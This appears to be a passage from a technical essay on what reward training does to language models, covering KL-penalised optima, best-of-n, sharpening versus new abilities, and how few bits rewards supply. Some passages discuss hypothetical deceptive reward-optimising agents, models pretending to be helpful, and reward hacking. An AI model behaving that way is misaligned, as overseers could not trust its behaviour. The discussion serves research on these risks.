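ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. The formula comes from ranking all outputs by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) at rank u, and the average logarithm of that density is the expression above. It comes to 0.92 bits for n = 4 and 8.5 bits for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds less than 1 bit.

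Many papers treated this expression as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model produces two outputs with equal probability and one has a higher reward, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is more typical of long responses.

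In the three-answer example, taking the best of five raises the third answer's probability to 67%. The actual KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats, well below the bound of 0.81 and close to that of the penalised optimum with β at 0.5. A variant called soft best-of-n picks among the n outputs at random, with more weight on higher rewards. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), its distribution approaches the exponentially reweighted one as n grows, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. A developer can therefore approximate the penalised optimum by sampling from an unchanged base model, though this may take many samples if high-reward outputs are rare.

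### How close does training get?

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With β at 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct solution, the optimal policy would solve it 99.8% of the time. But a training run that samples five attempts per prompt would almost never produce a correct solution, so there would be nothing to reinforce. In this case, the formula greatly overstates what training is likely to achieve.

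Training may not follow the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines how software estimates the KL penalty from sampled text. Subtracting the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the same log-ratio directly to the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it does not consistently move the model towards the reference. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this second method made training unstable at some settings.

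GRPO adds a different estimate of the KL penalty to the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is also biased. In their expression for the gradient, the policy's probabilities cancel on average, leaving the gradient of KL(reference||policy) at each token instead of the usual KL(policy||reference). Training with this method was stable, but the exponential formula is no longer the solution to the problem the algorithm optimizes.

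A policy can stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Performance on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting for similar gains on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own samples, which means that training can only build on outputs that already have an appreciable probability.

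This weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments that the KL term accounts for the success of RLHF, namely that reinforcement learning without it leads to degeneration. The optimum without a KL penalty is degenerate, but a finite training run may not reach it. Shenfeld and colleagues' results also don't show that the policy is a reweighted base model. They measured KL(base||policy) on the new task, which can be low even if the policy doesn't keep the base model's proportions among equally good answers.

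### Collapse onto abstention

In experiments from August 2026, Che and colleagues found that models stopped answering questions they could still answer correctly, despite a KL penalty. The reward was meant to discourage guessing. It was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed negative amount for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores −4.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right.

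The problem arises because the network computes a score and converts it into a probability p of answering. A small change in the score changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and this factor multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the penalty. The factor is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. So once the model has almost stopped answering, the penalty barely moves it back towards the base model.

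The usual KL penalty, KL(policy||base), also penalizes never answering only modestly. If the base model answers 88% of the time, a policy that always abstains has a divergence of 2.12 nats, or about 3 bits. With β at 0.05, that lowers the objective by only 0.11. The reverse divergence, KL(base||policy), goes to infinity as the policy's probability of answering approaches zero.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 held-out questions of the kind it knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs that removed the reward signal from the questions it usually got wrong, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7B model,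 the median also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

The exponential formula doesn't predict this collapse, since it raises the odds of answering a question that the model will probably get right. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate adjustable score for every question would, with a small β, settle on answering the right ones. The collapse occurs because questions share parameters, so losses on difficult questions suppress answers to easy ones. It also requires that answering everything loses points on average, a condition the researchers built their training mix to meet. Their models chose between two designated first tokens, and the experiments did not cover refusals in free-form text.

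Reversing the penalty would help, but only modestly, even though the reversed penalty becomes infinite if the policy drops any of the base model's answers entirely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under KL(base||policy), the total share of all strategies other than the best is at most proportional to β. In the three-answer example with β at 0.01, the two wrong answers have a combined probability of about 0.8% under the reversed penalty, compared with about 10^−43 under the usual one. Both optima are concentrated, but only the reversed penalty would leave the wrong answers likely enough to turn up in samples.

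### Conditioned predictor or agent?

Even a policy that matched the formula could work in more than one way internally. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, that an RLHF model still predicts text, but under some condition that leads to high reward. Alternatively, the model could be an agent that optimises for reward, possibly deceptively. Developers can try to choose a safe condition for a predictor, but changing the condition may not change an agent's objective.

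Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think Korbak and colleagues' result would support it if it held in practice. But a base model has to predict people who plan and pursue goals, so it probably contains mechanisms for doing the same. Reward training might repurpose those mechanisms to choose the model's own outputs, and might discard the rest of the predictor.

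Another of their doubts concerns description length, because reward training has to store in the weights a condition that a prompt would supply from outside. A condition such as "the author is helpful in the right way" might take more bits to specify than an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward. This is a reason for caution, but it is hard to weigh because nobody can calculate the two lengths.

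It may also be unclear which condition the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The formula can't distinguish between them because it specifies probabilities separately for each prompt, so two models could match it on every training prompt and behave differently on others.

Hubinger and colleagues also treat the low variety of RLHF outputs as a sign that real models depart from Korbak and colleagues' theoretical limit. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis makes this less convincing, because a weak penalty and unequal rewards produce low variety even at the optimum. A better sign of departure would be a change in the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs that earn the same reward, because the formula keeps that ratio the same as in the base model.

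## Does reinforcement learning add anything the base model did not already favour?

On mathematics and coding problems with a checkable answer, much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from making the base model's likely outputs more likely. For two Qwen models, careful sampling from the base model recovers more than four fifths of the gain on a standard mathematics test without any training. But favouring likely outputs can't help where the base model's most likely answer is wrong, and in some experiments models have learned through reinforcement learning to regularly give correct answers that they almost never gave before.

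### The power distribution

*Sharpening* means moving probability towards outputs that the base model already rated as relatively likely. The simplest formal version is the *power distribution*, which raises each output's base probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to add up to one:

power(y) = base(y)^α / Z

This multiplies every code length by α and then subtracts the same number of bits from each. If one output's code was 3 bits longer than another's, it is now 3α bits longer.

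*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that this is a special case of the reweighting formula. If the reward for an output is its log-probability under the base model, the best policy under a KL penalty is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β.

A reward from an answer checker can favour different answers than sharpening does. In the earlier example with three answers, reward raised the only correct answer from 20% to 65%. Sharpening with α at 2 lowers it to 11% and raises the first answer, which is wrong, from 50% to 66%. Sharpening also changes the ratio between equally good answers, which reweighting preserves. With α at 4, a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 16 to 1.

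Sharpening therefore improves accuracy only when correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Tomihari and Sato prove that the rate at which accuracy changes as α rises equals the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the power distribution. When they sharpened a network with random weights as a control, its outputs became more likely but its accuracy stayed at zero.

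Developers already sharpen models in a cruder way by lowering the *temperature*, which applies the power to each next-token distribution separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that this does not produce the power distribution. The following example, adapted from theirs, has three possible two-token messages and α at 2:

| Message | Base model | Power distribution | Token by token |
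|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 44% | 55% | 38% |
| BA | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| BB | 28% | 22% | 31% |

AB is the most likely message, but B is the more likely first token because two messages start with it. Lowering the temperature favours B at the first step and so makes AB less likely. To sharpen the distribution over whole messages, a sampler must also account for how the probability spreads out after each token. Tomihari and Sato derive the exact difference between the two methods from the entropy of the possible continuations. In this example, the difference doubles the odds of starting with A.

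### Base models overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models cannot. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts solves a task. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt therefore appears at least once in about 92% of batches of 256 attempts.

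The mathematics tests compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. All models received the same prompts, without worked examples. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead on every benchmark, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Tests on code and on mathematics with images showed the same crossover, although most of those models had instruction tuning before the reinforcement learning.

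Both trends can occur at once. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.05%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

The trained model's solutions are likely under the base model. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's perplexity on these solutions matched the lower part of the range for its own solutions, but they checked only two competition problems, with 16 responses each. Karan and Du similarly found that the trained model's responses to MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, clustered at the highest likelihoods under the base model.

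### Why rare solutions lose out

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues found that as training went on, the trained model's solutions became steadily more likely under the base model. Training mostly improved performance on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood. It tended to make correct solutions even less likely when they started out unlikely.

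They trace this to the fact that the policy learns from its own samples. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per response, the average push on a response's score is

probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 20% and 2%, and everything else is wrong. The average reward is 0.22, so the common solution gets a push of 0.156 and the rare one a push of 0.0156. The ratio between their probabilities therefore grows, even though both are right. The reweighting formula would keep that ratio at 10 to 1, so this is one way real training departs from it.

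Problems also affect one another through the shared weights, as in the collapse onto abstention. To a first approximation, an update on one response changes the log-probability of another by

learning rate × similarity of the two gradients × (reward − baseline)

The similarity term is called the *neural tangent kernel*. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates increasingly affected responses outside the training batch, and that correct solutions to other problems became less likely. This interference correlated strongly with the drop in pass@128. For example, Qwen2.5-Math can solve a problem either in words or by writing code. Solutions in words were more successful on the training problems, so training gradually eliminated code solutions, even though they had started with higher accuracy on the Minerva benchmark.

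*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the same kernel to explain the loss of variety. The paper splits the kernel into two components and finds that when the model's internal representations vary little between examples, reinforcement learning updates systematically raise its confidence. Roughly, an update that makes the model more confident on one prompt also makes it more confident on many others. This can happen even if the reward doesn't favour a narrow set of answers. The paper's proposed training method, which updates the final classifier first, speeds up learning but raises confidence further, so it doesn't remedy the loss of variety.

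Falling entropy only partly explains why pass@k declines. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A run with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) had similar single-attempt accuracy to a run without the penalty, but much lower pass@128.

### Matching reinforcement learning by sampling

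If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model, sampling from a sharpened base model should work about as well. Karan and Du tried this without training or an answer checker. They could not sample from the power distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It compares only two texts at a time, so Z cancels out.

The base model writes a draft. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and either keeps or discards the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities under the base model, raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. Karan and Du worked in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block and α set to 4. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary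 sampling.

They compared the results with GRPO training on the MATH problem set. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
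| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics, the domain used for GRPO training, and beats it on programming. Low-temperature sampling alone produces much of the gain. Power sampling's outputs also remain varied. On MATH500, its pass@k is higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matches the base model's at large k.

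Karan and Du's most striking margin over GRPO, 59.8 percentage points on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. That model's accuracy fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after GRPO, so the comparison is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do.

Fine-tuning can also build sharpening into a model's weights. Tomihari and Sato ran power sampling on 500 training problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs, again without checking any answers. Its accuracy on MATH500 under ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%.

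### Is the power distribution the right target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) argues that these samplers don't reach the power distribution. At high α, Karan and Du's algorithm behaves like a hill climber that keeps whichever version is more likely. A plain search that copies the most likely partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for a more elaborate power sampler. On this account, the samplers succeed because they pick out likely texts, and the exact distribution matters little.

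Talwar and colleagues then trained models towards the power distribution directly, with the starting model's own log-probability as the reward. The results were noisy and depended on the model:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500, low temperature | MATH500, trained | GPQA, low temperature | GPQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7 | 43.6 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
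| Qwen2.5-7B base | 63.1 | no score | 31.4 | no score |

The base model has no score because its answers collapsed into very short ones. This follows from the definition of the power distribution, which multiplies a text's code length by α, since every extra token adds to that length. Suppose a base model has one short, useless answer with a code length of 10 bits and about a million full solutions of 21 bits each. The full solutions together have a probability of one half, and the short answer has a probability of about one in a thousand. With α at 4, the short answer becomes about 17 million times as likely as all the full solutions combined.

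The claim that reinforcement learning turns a base model into its power distribution is probably false if taken literally, because reward-trained models don't usually collapse in this way. In Karan and Du's test, GRPO lengthened the average answer from 600 tokens to 671. The evidence that trained models produce text that is likely under the base model also rests on perplexity or average log-likelihood, which are measured per token and don't penalise length. The results better fit the looser claim that training favours solutions whose individual steps are likely under the base model, while the checker rules out short wrong answers. Talwar and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about this looser claim, since the only two models that gave usable results had already been through instruction tuning.

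### Evidence that training goes further

Language models learn from such vast and varied text that it is hard to tell what a base model could already do. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training small models only on chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made from possible continuations of a position, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

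On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred, as the sharpening account predicts. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made correct moves common that had been nearly absent. It also reinforced wrong moves on these puzzles, which helps explain why accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models. The comparison is with the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, so some of the rare moves may have been more common before fine-tuning. Even so, sharpening would not make a nearly absent move common.

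Pretraining still mattered a great deal in this experiment. A model's log-loss on human games predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining data also improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chess to two general language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but their puzzle accuracy levelled off early. Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 didn't raise the level they reached, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge of chess rather than reasoning skill.

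Longer training may also change the result. Tomihari and Sato cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues report that models given prolonged reinforcement learning can beat base models even in broad pass@k tests. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline usually seen in such tests to short training runs and over-specialised pretraining. Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones.

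The choice of training problems makes a difference too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with standard GRPO beat their base models at large k in two of twelve comparisons, while models trained with the group's own method, SELF, did so in nine. SELF skips problems that the model already solves when it always picks the most likely token, and uses the reversed KL penalty, KL(base||policy). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the scores were 67.6% for the base model, 58.6% for GRPO and 72.0% for SELF. The loss of rare solutions therefore seems to come from the usual training method, not from reward training in general.

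### Was the ability already there?

Pass@k is an imperfect test of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings them out. A language model gives practically every text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

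The limit on attempts, k, is still a choice. With 1,024 attempts, a model will probably find a solution if its correct solutions have a combined code length of up to about 10 bits. At 20 bits, it would need around a million attempts. If training makes such a solution routine, the ability counts as new when k is 1,024 but old when k is 10 million. Reporting how many bits the solution took before and after training is more informative.

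The question is even harder to answer for multi-step solutions. If a solution needs five steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 10%, the whole solution has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If reinforcement learning makes that solution common, it has combined steps the base model already took, and whether this counts as a new ability depends on how one defines "new ability".

A change in pass@k also doesn't show what training did. The average can fall even if the model has learned to solve a few new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Sharpening alone can also make pass@k rise. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with α at only 1.5, its pass@k at large k went up, although the reward used only the starting model's own probabilities. This can happen when wrong answers are scattered. If a correct solution has a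 probability of 1% and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong ones, an α of 1.5 raises the correct solution to about 3%. So the *ProRL* result wouldn't by itself refute the sharpening account.

Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models sometimes got right. For the base model, they found valid reasoning on five of six problems, and for the trained model, on four of six. The crossover on coding problems is harder to attribute to luck, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

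### How far likelihood explains reasoning

By a rough estimate from Karan and Du's results, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, it recovers 92% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B. For models of this size, likelihood under the base model seems to explain most of the gain in mathematics from a fairly short training run, and a less predictable share of the gain on other tasks.

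These percentages probably shouldn't be extended to the much larger training runs behind current reasoning models. Pretraining is most likely to have made likelihood a good guide to correctness on problems that the base model gets right fairly often. On harder problems, an outside check has to override the base model's likelihoods, as apparently happened with Shen and colleagues' chess puzzles. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction with an environment over many turns might also extend what models can do, and some agents trained that way do exceed their base models' pass@k.

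## How many bits does reward training put into a model?

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, while ordinary text supplies information with every token. The resulting change to the model can also be small. In one experiment, an update of 208 bits raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The small number of bits limits how much new knowledge a model can get from rewards, but even a few bits can change its behaviour a lot by redirecting abilities it already has.

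### One bit per attempt

Suppose a model has to learn a random six-digit code. A training text that contains the code supplies all 19.9 bits at once. If the model has to guess instead, and a checker only marks each guess right or wrong, it will need about 500,000 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. Nearly every guess fails, and because failure is the expected result, it carries almost no information.

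Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, gives the general formulas. If a model gives the right answer probability p, seeing that answer provides −log2 p bits, which is the answer's code length. Finding out only whether the model's own answer was right provides, on average, at most

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and it peaks at 1 bit when p is one half.

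| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass/fail result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The pass/fail result is the more informative of the two once the model is right more than half the time. But a model starting from random weights would spend most of its training near the top of the table. Patel argues that this is why reinforcement learning depends on a base model that already succeeds fairly often.

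Attempts can also be very long. In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

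The figure for pretraining includes a lot of useless information. Part of it is the unavoidable entropy of the text. In Patel's example, a model given the prompt "Bob's favorite color is" can't reliably predict the next word, and learning the answer gives it no general knowledge. Ord adds that much of what is learnable has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. So the ratio of useful bits between pretraining and reward training is probably less extreme than the ratio of total bits, though nobody has measured it.

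### What the limit applies to

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) proves a version of the one-bit limit for policy gradients. Once the policy has produced an attempt, the gradient of that attempt's log-probability does not depend on the reward function. A REINFORCE update therefore depends on the reward function only through the number that multiplies this gradient, which is the reward minus the baseline. If that number can take B values, the update provides at most log2 B bits about the reward function, regardless of model size.

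The proof bounds how much training can reveal about the reward function, which defines what counts as success. It doesn't bound how many weights an update changes, how much they change, or how much information the update takes from the problems themselves or from the text an agent receives from its environment.

Other training methods can provide more information per attempt. A reward for partial success can take more than two values, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Schulman notes that an algorithm that also trains the model to predict its observations might learn much more, so the limit of roughly one bit may apply only to policy gradients.

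If rewards provide so little information, a small set of trainable weights should be enough to store it. Schulman tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. On two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B learned as well with rank 1, the smallest possible, as with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists similar results, including a study of RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

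These results fit the bit count but don't test it closely. One of Schulman's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. According to research that Schulman cites, neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the most the rewards could have carried. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

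### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried much smaller updates. Their method, TinyLoRA, first breaks each weight matrix W into its main directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It keeps only the strongest directions, represented by the matrices U, Σ and V, and changes the weights to

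W + UΣ(v1P1 + v2P2 + …)Vᵀ

The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v1, v2 and so on, which scale each random recombination of the main directions. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They used GRPO with a reward for an exactly correct answer and no KL penalty. With 13 trainable parameters, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so the update is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

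Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem each time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. The true ceiling is lower because the model usually succeeded, which made the results more predictable. Each result carries at most 0.80 bits at a 76% success rate and at most 0.44 bits at 91%. If accuracy during training stayed between those two rates, the rewards carried no more than about 72,000 bits in total. The final update could store less than 1% of that.

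Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to how each separates useful information from noise. A worked solution contains both useful steps and incidental choices of wording, and supervised training has to fit all of it. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to right answers correlate with reward, so their effects add up over many attempts while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, gives much the same explanation for the success of reinforcement learning in general. He also says that reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, though he presents no measurements.

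The comparison doesn't show that small updates require a sparse reward, because the two methods differed in their data as well as their objectives. The worked solutions came from outside the model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA updates by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model, itself trained with reinforcement learning, gave feedback on every token the student wrote. In mathematics, this produced about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps.

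### How large was the improvement?

The gain from 76% to 91% depends on a baseline that changes within the paper. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems from the MATH collection and took their figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from earlier work. In those figures, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scores 88.2% on GSM8K.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
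|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 parameters | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 parameters | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion parameters | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

With the higher baseline, training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K. Some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect the prompt or answer format rather than better arithmetic. The improvement on harder tests is more convincing. On average across the six tests, training 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%.

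The results are also strongest for Qwen models. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, where just writing longer answers can help a good deal. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that training may have changed only its style. A small update could also help through sharpening, which likewise relies on what the model already favours.

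### 208 bits, given the model

To use the 208-bit update, a receiver would also need all the weights of the model it modifies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the procedure that generates TinyLoRA's fixed matrices. The weights alone take up about 122 billion bits.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a weight update. As with ordinary description length, a program that reaches the score gives only an upper limit on the complexity. By this definition, the experiment shows that reaching about 91% accuracy on GSM8K with this particular model takes at most 208 bits plus a short script.

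That model had already been instruction-tuned, so it wasn't a base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters a great deal. The pretrained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best results. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. Morris and colleagues' results hint at something similar. With 196 parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made 87% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which isn't labeled "Instruct", made only 29%. Turning a true base model into a good reasoning model may therefore take much more than 208 bits.

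### What a short update guarantees

A 208-bit update can store only about a dozen random five-digit numbers, far too little to memorise the answers to 7,500 problems. High accuracy on the training problems must therefore come mostly from something that also works on other problems of the same kind.

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose an update has a code length of C bits, in a code chosen before training, and the model is trained on m problems. If one estimates its training accuracy from many sampled answers per problem, then with 95% confidence its accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least

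training accuracy − √((0.69C + 2 ln C + 3.7) / 2m)

The subtracted term is about 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems. It is over 4,000 points for a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, so the formula gives no guarantee there. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6% to 11% below the measured accuracy and well above the base model's accuracy.

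The formula counts only the length of the final update, not the search that found it. Zhu and colleagues used this by training a teacher with a much larger update, then distilling what it had learned into a small one. The small updates kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance and were on average about 15,000 times more compressible. The length of an update is therefore a poor guide to how much computation or information went into finding it.

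The guarantee also covers only the measured reward on problems from the same source. If a policy succeeds by reward hacking, the formula guarantees that it will keep earning reward on new problems from that source. The formula doesn't predict what the policy will do when the task or the reward changes.

### Can a few bits change a model's aims?

Some AI safety researchers argue that if nearly all the information in a model comes from human writing, the model remains mostly an imitator, and its habits and motives should remain largely human-like. Ord's rough figures for GPT-4 imply about 30 trillion bits from pretraining. The rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training carried less than one five-millionth of that.

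Comparing code lengths leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a programming problem has a single correct solution of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model that picks tokens at random needs about 1,660 bits to encode the solution. A base model that finds it once in 1,000 attempts needs about 10 bits, and a reward-trained model that finds it 90% of the time needs about 0.15 bits. Pretraining accounts for more than 99% of the reduction, even though reward training is what makes the model useful.

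This is good evidence about the source of the model's knowledge, but much weaker evidence about its aims, because an aim may take very few bits to specify once the model has the knowledge to pursue it. For example, a chess program might estimate the value of each possible move and play the one with the highest value. Reversing the sign of its estimates would make it play the move it had rated lowest. That change takes one bit and leaves the program's knowledge of chess intact, but changes its aim from winning to losing.

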